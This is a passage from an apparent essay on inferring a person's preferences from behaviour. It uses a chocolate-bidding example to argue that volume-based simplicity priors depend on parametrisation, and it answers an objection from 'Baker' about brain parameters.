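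If the regions are otherwise alike, the odds that the bidder prefers milk are 23 to 1 after 10,000 bids and 105 to 1 after a million. With ten irrelevant features like the wrapper, the odds are about 3 × 10^13 to 1 after only 10,000 bids. If the modeller had used u³ in the second region and w in the first, the same bids would have given the same odds in favour of dark. Each region can produce the same bids either way, and no bid provides evidence about which chocolate the person prefers.

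A change of parametrisation can therefore shift the odds by a factor that keeps growing with the data, whereas a change of programming language shifts them by at most a fixed factor. Volume also can't favour a pair over its negation if the model can represent −p and −R by reversing the signs of some parameters and the prior is symmetric under that reversal, because the two then have exactly the same volume.

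Baker could reply that the relevant parameters are those of the brain, which no modeller chooses. Volume in that space might indicate which circuits a developing brain is likely to form, and would then be evidence about people. But that evidence would come from neuroscience, not from a general preference for simplicity. It would also compare whole brains that behave alike, so someone would still have to decide which parts of a brain's circuits represent its goals and which produce its mistakes, as with the variables in Alice's program.
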